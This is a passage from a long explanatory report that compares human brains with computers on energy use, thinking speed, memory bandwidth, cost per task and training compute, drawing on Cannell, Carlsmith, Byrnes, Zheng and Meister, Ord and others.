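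The words "for its size" matter too, because Cannell thinks the brain could be about ten times smaller in each dimension, with shorter wires that would save energy. He objects that a brain this small would overheat. The same power would leave through a hundredth of the surface, and he calculates that it would reach about 1,180 kelvin if cooled only by radiation. But blood cools the real brain, and Byrnes notes that an engineer could use liquid at 1°C. The limit on size therefore comes partly from what evolution could do inside a warm body.

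Byrnes doubts that energy efficiency matters much for AGI. Even if a machine with human ability used a thousand times the brain's power, he wrote, its electricity would cost less than his local minimum wage. Cannell largely agreed, but noted that the world's entire energy supply of under 5 terawatts could run no more than 250 million such machines at 20 kilowatts each. He also thinks energy matters far more for robots, which have to carry their own supply.

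### Chips that imitate neurons

Neuromorphic chips copy some of the brain's ways of saving energy. They keep each weight next to the circuit that uses it, which saves the energy needed to fetch it from memory. Many also do work only when an impulse arrives. An ordinary processor wastes 50% to 98% of its multiplications on zeros, according to a white paper from the chip company Cerebras that Carlsmith cites. Skipping them all would cut the energy used for multiplication by a factor of 2 to 50, if finding the zeros took no energy.

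Some designs go further and do the arithmetic in analogue. Sarpeshkar estimates that an analogue circuit can multiply two 8-bit numbers with four to eight transistors, compared with about 3,000 for a digital one. The saving in energy is smaller, because an analogue circuit needs larger currents to keep noise down. The energy it needs grows so quickly with precision that digital circuits start to use less at around 8 bits. The best analogue accelerators in Cannell's survey, which includes predicted as well as known figures, come close to his estimate of the brain's efficiency, but only at less than 4 bits.

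The same features make these chips less flexible. A chip with weights built into the circuits that use them can't run a larger network by fetching it piece by piece. It also can't easily share one set of weights among a thousand users, as GPUs do to reduce the data moved per user. Cannell expects neuromorphic chips to close the rest of the gap with the brain eventually, but not to be very practical until ordinary chips have mostly stopped improving. Even then, he doubts they would replace GPUs completely.

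## Speed of thought in brains and computers

A neuron can fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry its impulses at about 100 metres per second. Processors run at around a billion cycles per second (1 gigahertz), and signals cross their wires at roughly half the speed of light. On both counts the processor is about a million times faster, as Cannell points out in *Brain Efficiency*. But people speak at two or three words a second, and no language model writes millions of words a second, so a computer with human intelligence would not necessarily think a million times faster than a person.

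One reason is that a thought takes a great many hardware steps. A large language model may need hundreds of billions of FLOP for a single token. The processor can do many of these at once, but not all of them, because each of the model's layers needs the output of the one before. The other reason is that when a processor serves a single user, fetching a large model's parameters from memory usually takes much longer than the arithmetic.

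### How fast a language model can write

A language model normally writes one token at a time and can't start the next until it has the last. For every token, the processor reads all the active parameters from memory again. This puts a ceiling on the speed that one user sees:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

A model with 10 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (2 bytes), fills 20 of the 24 gigabytes of memory on the RTX 4090, the graphics card Byrnes used in his estimate. The card reads about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so it can read the whole model 50 times a second. It has to do this once for each token, which limits it to 50 tokens per second at most. Each token takes 20 billion FLOP, so the card's arithmetic units, which perform 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could handle 4,000 tokens per second. They therefore sit idle almost 99% of the time.

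Engineers can raise the ceiling by reading fewer bytes or by reading them faster. Storing each parameter in 4 bits cuts the reading to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy. Some models also read fewer bytes because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Dividing a model among several cards lets them read their shares at the same time, although they lose some time sending results to each other. Long conversations lower the ceiling because the processor also has to read its stored record of the text so far.

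*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) collects measurements of human typing, speaking and reading speeds. The table converts these speeds and the example above to words per minute, counting a token as three-quarters of a word and a word as five characters.

| Activity | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 |
| Speech, at the recommended pace for a presentation | 160 |
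| Reading | about 340 to 540 |
| 10-billion-parameter model on one card, 16 bits | up to 2,250 |
| The same model at 4 bits | up to 9,000 |
| The same model at 16 bits, divided among ten cards | up to 22,500 |

On one card, then, this model could write about 14 times as fast as a person speaks and four to seven times as fast as a person reads, which is a large advantage but far less than a millionfold one.

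The speed of silent thought is harder to compare with a computer's. Jiang (2026) notes in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that existing measurements all come from people acting through an ordinary body, and do not rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings. Nobody has measured such a stream. If it exists, comparing computers with human speech exaggerates the computers' lead.

A model's response time depends as much on how many tokens it writes as on how fast it writes them. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers takes 200 seconds at 50 tokens per second, so a person who sees the answer at once is much faster. GPT-6 Astra, which takes an average of 40 minutes per computer task, as mentioned earlier, is not obviously faster than a competent office worker.

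### A thousand copies or one fast mind

The thousand GPUs needed to hold Cannell's brain-sized network in memory could do about a thousand times as much arithmetic as one copy uses. According to Cannell, they would run a thousand copies at about the speed of a brain rather than one copy a thousand times faster, for the same reason as with the language model.

Suppose each card holds its share of the network in 24 gigabytes of memory and reads 1,000 gigabytes per second. Reading everything once takes 24 milliseconds. If the network must update 100 times a second, as Cannell assumes, one copy runs at less than half speed, however much spare arithmetic capacity there is. Once a card has fetched a connection's strength, though, it can use that value for a thousand copies almost as easily as for one. The spare capacity therefore increases throughput but does not reduce latency.

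The same thing happens when a company serves a language model to the public. The RTX 4090 in the example could serve up to 80 users at 50 tokens per second each, because they would all share each reading of the parameters. Beyond 80 users, arithmetic would become the limit and each new user would slow down the others. In practice the card could serve fewer than 80, because each conversation needs its own memory.

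Cannell's result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that the GPU reads every connection at every step. If an average synapse receives at most one impulse a second, no more than about one connection in a hundred is active in any 10-millisecond step. Hardware that fetched only the active connections could run a single copy much faster, but GPUs are bad at this because they read memory in blocks.

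The second assumption is that the network needs as much memory as the brain has synapses. If Byrnes's original estimate of 10 gigabytes is right, each of a thousand cards would hold only 10 megabytes. That would fit in the much faster memory on the processor itself, and the main delay would then be communication between the cards. Estimates of how fast one artificial mind could think therefore depend partly on how much the brain is thought to store.

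Whether a thousand minds of ordinary speed can replace one fast mind depends on the work. A thousand copies of a mind could read a thousand books in the time one copy takes to read one, or try a thousand approaches to a problem at once. But they couldn't finish a long proof any sooner than a single copy could if each line depended on the one before.

### What speed costs in energy

Cannell's answer to why the brain is so slow is that it saves energy. He calculates that a digital circuit running at the low voltages of neurons could still switch about a thousand times faster than they do. What it couldn't do is switch that fast on the brain's power. If each operation uses a fixed amount of energy, then power rises in proportion to speed:

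| Speed of a brain-like device | Power | Heat leaving each square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilohertz, the brain's top rate | 10 watts | 1 kilowatt |
| 1 megahertz | 10 kilowatts | 1 megawatt, similar to a GPU |
| 1 gigahertz | 10 megawatts | 1 gigawatt |

In the last row, a brain-sized device that could lose heat only by radiation would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Spreading its parts out would cool them, but signals would then have further to travel, which would use more energy and slow the device down.

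On this model, running a mind faster increases the power it draws but not the energy it uses per thought. The megahertz device does a thousand hours of thinking in one hour and uses 10 kilowatt-hours, the same as the slow device would use over the thousand hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs a dollar, so cost would be no reason to run such a mind slowly. The obstacles would be cooling it and getting enough bandwidth between its parts.

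Real chips do worse than this because they need a higher voltage to run faster, and doubling the voltage quadruples the energy per thought.

Cannell also thinks that a slow device with a huge memory is better than a fast one with a small memory. Both could run on 10 watts, because power limits how much information a device can move each second. He argues that anything that learns must at least store its own history. He estimates that a person's lifetime of sensory input compresses to about 10¹⁵ bits, which is about what he thinks the synapses can hold, and he doubts that this is a coincidence.

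### How many steps a thought takes

Even a slow brain can react quickly if each thought needs few steps. People can recognize what is in a complex scene within 100 milliseconds to a second. Cannell allows about 10 milliseconds for each stage of processing, in which neurons gather a few impulses and send on the result, so there is time for only 10 to 100 stages in sequence. He concludes that the brain uses close to the minimum number of steps, and that a superintelligence therefore couldn't think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock speed.

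The count of stages is sound for recognition at a glance, and it resembles the number of layers in networks that engineers build. ResNet-152, the image classifier mentioned earlier, has 152 layers, and image networks with fewer than ten layers also work, though less accurately. But a stage in the brain may do more than a layer in a network. The network that imitated a single detailed neuron needed seven layers, so ten stages of such neurons could correspond to 70 layers. A low count also doesn't establish the minimum, which would require showing that every network with fewer stages fails at the task.

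The conclusion is much weaker for longer thinking. A person who spends five minutes multiplying two long numbers on paper has time for 30,000 stages of 10 milliseconds each, while a computer needs very few steps. Cannell concedes in a footnote that the brain is probably inefficient at such tasks, which mattered little in its evolution. Many hard problems are more like multiplication than like seeing. A better method can remove most of the steps. For example, counting shows that 21 pigeons can't each have their own hole out of 20, without trying any arrangements. A superintelligence with better methods could be far faster than an artificial brain with the same clock speed.

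The brain may also have parts that a faster machine could leave out. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes suggests that the whole cerebellum is a workaround for neurons' slow signals.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, measured human speed in another way, by how much information a person's behavior contains. They measured this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Across many kinds of activity, they found a rate of about 10 bits per second.

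The calculation for typing, for example, gives 10 bits per second. An advanced typist presses ten keys a second, and each character carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Typists slow down sharply when the letters are random, which shows that they rely on this predictability. Small differences in how hard the typist hits a key don't count because they don't change the text.

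In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which is a rate of about 11.8 bits per second. Slow fingers do not explain this rate, because studying the cube involves hardly any movement.

| Activity | Bits per second |
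|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Tetris, top players | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognizing objects | 30 to 50 |

The figures differ by a factor of ten, so "10 bits per second" is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Other work is consistent with that estimate. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* measured 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a mouse, and *The restless brain* cites estimates of 100 bits per second or less for conscious awareness. The senses take in far more information. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second.

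Critics mostly object to what the measure leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, says coordinating the joints requires 465 bits per second. It has a commercial interest in high data rates, but its figure doesn't contradict the lower one. As Jiang explains, the 10 bits include deciding which face of a cube to turn, but not gripping the cube or moving the fingers.

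Zheng and Meister also considered whether people absorb much more from their surroundings without noticing. In one experiment, kittens grew up seeing only vertical stripes, and their visual cortex partly reorganized. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, they saw about 40 of the 180 degrees of possible orientations, so learning which orientations their world contained took only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Zheng and Meister's calculation is correct, but it covers a very simple kind of learning. Learning to walk or to recognize a voice could take far more information, and they don't calculate how much.

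The answer affects Cannell's argument about memory. At Zheng and Meister's rate, a person who memorized things day and night for a century would take in about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 4 gigabytes, which is roughly 1/30,000 of Cannell's lifetime total. If the brain doesn't store most sensory input, the need to store a life's history can't explain why it has so much memory and runs so slowly.

On the same scale, the language model writing 50 tokens per second produces nearly 200 bits per second, about 20 times the typist's rate. But the rate of output doesn't measure the thinking behind it. A chess player choosing among 32 legal moves produces at most five bits. If the choice takes ten minutes, the rate is less than a hundredth of a bit per second. A grandmaster's move contains no more information than a beginner's.

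Zheng and Meister are most puzzled that people think about only one thing at a time. Chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, although following several lines at once would be a great advantage. A shortage of neurons doesn't seem to be the cause. A fruit fly flies, navigates and courts with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex has enough for 5,000 flies. Meister told Scientific American that the gap between sensing and acting would be less extreme if people had a thousand parallel thoughts at 10 bits per second each. One possible explanation is that the first brains steered an animal through water towards food, and an animal can go only one way at a time. Nothing suggests that machines share this limit, and a data centre already runs thousands of trains of thought at once.

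A faster connection to a computer probably wouldn't help people keep up. Zheng and Meister predict that someone with a high-bandwidth brain implant would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work just as well. Jiang is more hopeful about moderate gains, because an implant can bypass a damaged body and correct errors, but doubts that communication would become orders of magnitude faster.

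### What faster thinking cannot hurry

Most projects involve waiting as well as thinking. If thinking takes up a share p of a project's time and becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up 90% of the time, a mind that thinks a thousand times faster finishes the project in about a tenth of the time. Even infinitely fast thinking would only halve the length of a project in which thinking takes up half the time.

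A biologist might spend one month of the year planning and interpreting experiments and eleven months waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond. An AI that did the thinking a thousand times faster would finish the same work in a little over eleven months instead of twelve. It might save much more time by choosing better experiments, running several at once or replacing some with simulations, but those gains come from better decisions or more laboratory space. Speed helps more in mathematics, which has almost no experiments to wait for.

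The people who work with an AI also limit how fast work gets done. The model in the first example could write a 100,000-word report in about 45 minutes, but a manager would need three to five hours to read it, and longer to check it. A company could let the AI act without that check, but as long as the company wants a person to approve each decision, a faster model mostly adds to the backlog of unread reports.

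## What today's models and robots cost to run compared with a person

A language model answering an ordinary question uses about as much energy as a human brain does in a minute. An AI agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to work through a task, can use as much energy on one task as a brain does in a working day. Whether the machine or the person is more efficient depends on how long the person would take to do the same work, and on whether the comparison counts the energy used by the person's body and the machine's data centre. These energy comparisons don't show whether an agent is cheaper than an engineer.

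### Computation per token

If a model's size is public, anyone can estimate its computation with the rule of two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) lists 675 billion parameters for Mistral Large 3, an open model that Mistral Large 4 has since replaced, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025). Only 41 billion of those parameters are active at a time, because the model is a mixture of experts, a network that uses only a few of its many parts for any one token. Each token therefore takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and at 50 tokens per second the model needs about 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. That is about 1/240 of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match the brain.

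This doesn't make the model 240 times more efficient than a brain, because the two figures are for different work. Carlsmith's estimate covers everything a brain does, including moving and learning, while the model only processes text and images and writes text. If a tenth of the brain's computation were enough for that, the gap would shrink to a factor of 24. The gap also depends on where the brain falls in Carlsmith's range, from 2.4 times at the low end (10¹³ FLOP/s) to 24,000 times at the high end (10¹⁷ FLOP/s).

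Comparing whole tasks is fairer. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the brain performs in one second on Carlsmith's central figure. A person who sees the answer at once uses about the same amount. A person who thinks for an hour uses about 4,400 times more, but the model's saving is useful only if its answer is right.

The rule of two FLOP per parameter also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer. The rule doesn't cover memory either. The hardware has to hold all 675 billion parameters, which take up 1,350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so storing them on RTX 4090 cards would require 57 cards.

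FLOP are a poor guide to energy too. Suppose Mistral Large 3 reads a 500-token question and writes a 500-token answer. An H100 running at its peak of 2 × 10¹² FLOP per joule would use 41 joules for the arithmetic, about as much as a brain uses in two seconds, but real services use far more.

### Energy for one answer

Few companies publish how much energy their models use. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that in May 2025, 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many models, went through models whose developers had disclosed nothing that could be used to estimate their environmental impact. An early estimate of 3 watt-hours (Wh) per ChatGPT request became popular anyway. It came from multiplying Google's 2009 figure for the energy of a search by ten, because Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, had said in 2023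 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues examined, 53 repeated either the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison.

Google later metered the machines that ran its Gemini assistant and divided their energy use by the number of prompts (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). The median text prompt in May 2025 used 1/33 as much energy as a year earlier, at 0.24 Wh, or 864 joules. That much energy would run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds. It is about 20 times the ideal figure for Mistral Large 3, although Google's models may differ greatly in size and its typical prompt may be longer or shorter than 1,000 tokens.

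*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates from 13 sources and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. The table converts some of the adjusted estimates into brain time.

| Task | Energy | Time a 20-watt brain could run on it |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 1 minute |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 Wh | 9 minutes |
| Answer with extended reasoning | 4.7 Wh | 14 minutes |
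| Question with about 100,000 tokens of input | 40 Wh | 2 hours |
| Short video clip | 124 Wh | 6 hours |
| Task for a coding agent | 150 Wh | 7.5 hours |

The energy figure for a short answer is fairly reliable, since five independent estimates for the main chat assistants agree within a factor of 1.8. The figure for reasoning is much less reliable. Its ten estimates range from 1.1 to 34 Wh, and nine of them come from a single study that modeled the energy instead of measuring it.

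Whether the model or the brain uses less energy depends mostly on the question. Someone who knows the capital of Peru can say it in two seconds, during which the brain uses about 0.01 Wh. A model that takes 0.34 Wh to answer uses about 30 times as much. An advanced typist who already knew what to write could type a 250-word letter in about two minutes, and the brain would use 0.7 Wh. At 300 words an hour, a more realistic pace for composing prose, the letter would take 50 minutes and 17 Wh, about 50 times what the model uses.

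At a summit in India in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism of AI's electricity use by saying that training a human takes a lot of energy too (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said the fair test is to compare a trained model with a trained person on the same question, and that AI has probably already caught up (Business Today, 2026). On the figures above, he is right about questions that take a person more than a minute or so, provided the model answers them correctly and doesn't need a long chain of reasoning.

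### Energy for a long agent task

An agent might open a file, ask the model what to change, edit the file, run a test and ask again. Each result goes into a record that the model reads at the next call. If a task takes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the final record is 50,000 tokens long, but a model that reread the whole record so far at every call would process 1,275,000 tokens. Developers avoid much of this rereading by storing the model's intermediate results between calls, but every call still takes more energy.

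*Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared a single direct question with systems of one, two and four agents on five software tasks, including writing code and finding security flaws. More complex systems generally used more energy.

A small agent can still use little energy. *AgentStop* (2026) tested one that ran on consumer hardware, using an open model with about 3 billion active parameters to fix real software bugs. A task could take 8 to 10 minutes and 50 to 60 calls, and failed attempts used about 3 Wh each. A human brain, which draws about 20 watts, uses that much energy in nine minutes. If the failed attempts also lasted about nine minutes, the computer drew about as much power as a brain.

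Larger models need far more energy. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) estimates 6.7 thousandths of a watt-hour for each token that Claude Opus 4.6 writes, 2.4 for GPT-5.3-codex and 0.48 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini. An agent that wrote 20,000 tokens would therefore use 134, 49 or 10 Wh, enough to run a brain for nearly seven hours, about two and a half hours or half an hour, respectively. The choice of model changes the energy used by a factor of 14, without accounting for any differences in how well the three would do the task.

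Bahi's estimate of 150 Wh for a delegated task is therefore plausible for an agent that uses a leading model, but the evidence is limited. All six agent estimates in the database come from two analysts, who worked largely from token counts. A programmer's brain uses 20 Wh in an hour, so if Bahi's figure is right, the agent uses 7.5 times as much energy as the brain on a task that would take the programmer an hour, and about the same on one that would take seven or eight hours.

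If a billion people each gave an agent one such task a day, the agents would draw 6.25 gigawatts on average, about the output of six large nuclear reactors. Those people's brains would draw 20 gigawatts.

### What to count on each side

A brain can't run without a heart, lungs and stomach, and an office worker usually needs a computer as well. The table shows how long a person could work on the 150 Wh the agent used, depending on what the comparison includes.

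| What counts as the person's use | Rate | Time until the person matches the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 watts | 7.5 hours |
| Whole body | 100 watts | 1.5 hours |
| Whole body and a laptop | 175 watts | 51 minutes |
| Entire carbon footprint of a US resident | 1.7 kg of CO₂e per hour | about 2 minutes |

CO₂e, or carbon dioxide equivalent, combines all greenhouse gases, weighted by their warming effect. The last row assumes that generating the agent's electricity emits about 0.43 grams of CO₂e per watt-hour. The result changes by a factor of about 200 between the first row and the last, although the agent and its task stay the same.

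The choice of what to count also matters for the machine, though less. Of the 0.24 Wh for a Gemini prompt, the AI chips used 0.14, and the ordinary processors and memory around them used 0.06. Idle machines, which Google keeps ready for sudden demand, and overheads such as cooling used 0.02 each. Elsworth and colleagues got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the chips in the most efficient data centres. The machine looks better if that lower figure is compared with the energy used by a person's whole body, which uses as much in less than four seconds. The brain alone takes 43 seconds to use the full 0.24 Wh.

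It seems fairest to compare the energy use of chips with that of brains, or the energy use of data centres with that of bodies. A Gemini prompt uses as much energy as a brain does in 25 seconds by the first comparison, or as a body does in 9 seconds by the second. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model, which Elsworth and colleagues left out, or to raise the person.

The best-known comparison counts a person's entire carbon footprint during the time spent writing. In *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*, Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) assumed that a writer produces 300 words an hour, a pace that a magazine had attributed to Mark Twain. A 250-word page then takes 50 minutes. The average US resident causes about 15 tonnes of CO₂e a year, or 1.7 kilograms an hour, so the page accounts for 1,400 grams. The figure for a resident of India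 is 180 grams.

The paper estimates that ChatGPT emits 2.2 grams writing a page. Running the model accounts for 0.38 grams. The other 1.84 are a share of its training, assuming that OpenAI retrained the model every month and that users sent it 10 million queries a day. With ten times as many queries, each page's share of the training would be a tenth as large. Dividing the American writer's 1,400 grams by 2.2 gives about 640, though the paper reports that ChatGPT emits 1,100 times less.

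The result for illustration was similar. Tomlinson and colleagues divided an average price of $200 per illustration by an hourly rate of $62.50 to get 3.2 hours of work, which corresponds to 5,500 grams of CO2e at the US rate of emissions per person. For the image generator Midjourney, they used the highest figure its chief executive had suggested, 50 quadrillion operations per image, and calculated that each image takes 40 seconds on one graphics processor and emits 1.9 grams.

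Stefan Pauliuk, who works on life-cycle assessment (the study of a product's total environmental impact), objected in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression about the state-of-the-art*. A person's annual footprint includes holidays, home heating and public services, and he argued that hardly any of this belongs to an hour of writing. He thought it reasonable to include food and the office space the writer actually uses. Sasha Luccioni, speaking to VentureBeat, made the same objection and added that nobody can calculate a model's footprint without data on its hardware, energy use and energy sources. Don Patterson, who co-wrote the paper, accepted that deciding what to count is hard because "everything's interconnected".

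The objection is right, because the writer would heat their home and eat dinner whether or not they wrote the page. If we count only the writer's laptop, the page causes 27 grams of emissions, 12 times as much as ChatGPT. Pauliuk points out that people often generate many versions before they keep one. Ten versions would bring ChatGPT to 22 grams, close to the laptop. He criticizes the paper's method but still expects AI to do much better per unit of text, because a model is a highly efficient machine for producing it.

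Even by the paper's own accounting, the person using ChatGPT produces more emissions than ChatGPT does. Tomlinson and colleagues note that a US resident who spends a minute typing a request and four seconds waiting for the answer accounts for 30 grams of CO2e in that time. Adding this to ChatGPT's 2.2 grams cuts its advantage from 640 times to about 43.

An AI's energy use replaces a person's only if the person stops doing the work. *Measured from the feed* (2026) describes how film-makers often add generated clips to footage they have shot in the usual way, so the emissions of both count. People can also remain involved when a model writes software. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the code for *WFDB-x* (2026), a package for reading medical signals, in seven programming languages, but a person directed it with 250 messages and other people reviewed the result. A full account would include the time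 all these people spent and the time they would have needed without the model.

Some researchers have found the opposite of Tomlinson's result. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier work which found that language models probably caused about ten times as much CO₂ as manual software development on comparable tasks. Both results could be correct, because a model needs far fewer steps to write a page of prose than to write a working program.

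### Robots

A robot has to carry the energy for its body and for any computing it does on board. Tesla said in 2022 that its Optimus humanoid used about 100 watts sitting and 500 watts walking briskly, and had a 2.3 kilowatt-hour battery. A person walking briskly uses around 350 watts of food energy, so the difference in walking is small. In 2005 the engineer Steve Collins and colleagues described a two-legged machine that used about as little energy for its weight as a person does when walking on level ground. It could do little else, and they estimated that Honda's far more versatile Asimo needed at least ten times as much.

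The onboard computer is a better test of efficiency in thinking. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots released in 2025, draws 40 to 130 watts. By Nvidia's specifications, it can perform about 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second, or twice that if half of a network's parameters are zeros it can skip. The lower rate matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, but Thor uses two to seven times the brain's power. Matching the brain's rate of arithmetic doesn't give a robot a person's abilities. The robot may still lack the software, and it may also lack the memory. Thor has 128 gigabytes, while Cannell estimates the brain's storage at 100 terabytes and Byrnes at no more than 100 gigabytes.

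Memory bandwidth also affects how engineers design a robot's software. Helix, a control system that the company Figure announced in 2025, has one network of 7 billion parameters that interprets images and instructions seven to nine times a second. A second network, with 80 million parameters, turns the first one's output into movements 200 times a second. At 16 bits per parameter, running the large network eight times a second would require reading about 112 gigabytes per second from memory. Running it 200 times a second would require 2,800 gigabytes per second, roughly ten times Thor's memory bandwidth. The small network would need only 32 gigabytes per second to run at that rate.

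Figure runs both networks on the robot. A model the size of Mistral Large 3 wouldn't fit, since even at 4 bits per parameter it fills about 340 gigabytes, so a robot that used one would have to send its requests to a data centre. A delay of a second does little harm when the robot is planning how to clear a table, but it is too long for keeping balance. The robot's own power draw would also leave out the energy used in the data centre. One 4.7 Wh reasoning answer every minute would use an average of 282 watts there, more than twice the most that the robot's computer draws.

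Animals control their bodies with far less power. If their neurons use as much energy as human ones do on average, a rat's 200 million neurons run on about 0.05 watts, and a fruit fly's 200,000 or fewer run on under 50 millionths of a watt. Thor at full power uses as much as nearly 3,000 rat brains. No robot can do everything a rat does, such as climb, dig, find its own food and raise young, but a rat can't follow a spoken instruction to sort parcels, so the comparison applies to moving and surviving but hardly to intellectual work.

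### Money per task

At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the energy an engineer's brain uses in an hour costs about a fifth of a cent, while an hour of the engineer's time costs $120. The 150 Wh for an agent task costs 1.5 cents, but the company running the agent also has to pay for chips, buildings, staff and research.

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR also published a chart of how each model's horizon grows with spending on tokens. In December 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used this chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work. If a model costs $26 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $13.

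Because both axes of the chart are logarithmic, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. For each model, Ord drew the line that just touched the model's curve, which gave its lowest hourly cost. After that point, doubling the spending less than doubles the length of the tasks, and eventually the curve goes nearly flat.

| Worker | Task | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
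| Grok 4 | At its cheapest | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Where its curve goes flat | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes for a person | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours for a person | $120 |
| o3 | At its cheapest | $40 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours for a person | $350 |
| Software engineer | Any of these lengths | $120 |

GPT-5 fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, so it may be more expensive than the engineer even though its cost of $120 an hour looks similar. Suppose an employer has the agent try each task first, has a person check the result, and gives the task to the engineer if the agent has failed. If the agent costs a, the check costs c, the engineer costs h and the agent succeeds with probability p, the average cost per task is a + c + (1 − p)h. This is less than h only when a + c is less than ph.

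For the 45-minute task, GPT-5 costs $9.75 and the engineer $90. The employer saves money only if GPT-5 and the check together cost less than $45. The employer saves about $15 per task if the engineer can check the result in ten minutes, for $20, but loses about $5 if checking takes twenty minutes. For the two-hour task, GPT-5 costs $240 per attempt, and the employer loses $120 on average even if the check is free.

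Ord's figures are rough. METR's chart covered only a few models, all now old, and he suspects that it put the cost of OpenAI's models several times too high because METR had estimated their prices from an earlier model. If o3's cost were a third of what the chart shows, it would fall from $350 an hour to about $117, just below the engineer's rate. The lowest costs in the table are less doubtful, since even if the $0.40 were ten times too low, Grok 4 would still cost a thirtieth of the engineer's rate on the tasks that suit it best.

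Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. If that continues, agents will be able to do some long tasks well before using them makes financial sense. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that harder tasks often need more steps, and that a company pays for those steps on every use, whereas it can spread the cost of training over all its users. But it argues that Ord looked only at models that were the best available at release, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability has since fallen by roughly five to ten times a year.

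## How much data and computation it takes to learn

On common estimates, training a leading language model takes hundreds of times as much computation as a brain performs while a person grows up, and the training text has over a hundred thousand times as many words as a child encounters. The ratio for computation is very uncertain because nobody knows how much computation the brain performs. The ratio for words leaves out everything a child learns by looking, touching and trying things. Developers also need to train a model only once to run many copies of it, while each person has to learn from the beginning.

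### Lifetime compute

Researchers estimate lifetime compute, the computation a person's brain does while growing up, by multiplying the brain's rate of computation by the length of the upbringing. Carlsmith's central estimate of the rate, made for Open Philanthropy, was 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which gives 10²⁴ FLOP over a billion seconds. A billion seconds is almost 32 years, which is long for an upbringing, but using 20 years would only lower the result to 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Uncertainty about the brain's rate matters far more, since Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s puts lifetime compute anywhere from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

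The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-6 Astra's training run was probably larger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times count of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for Astra, up from 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for GPT-1 in 2018. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain would take five hours to do as much computation as GPT-1's training used, and about 32,000 years to do as much as Astra's.

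| Estimate of the brain's FLOP/s | Lifetime compute in FLOP | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training | Lifetimes in GPT-6 Astra's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 10¹⁴ (Byrnes's upper bound) | 10²³ | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5 | 10 |
| 10²¹ (Dettmers) | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 | 1/1,000 |

If Tim Dettmers's estimate of the brain's computation is right, training Astra took about as much computation as 12 days of one person's thinking. By every other estimate in the table, the largest training runs already use more computation than a human upbringing. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, it grows by a factor of 10,000, the ratio between the ends of Carlsmith's range, in less than six years.

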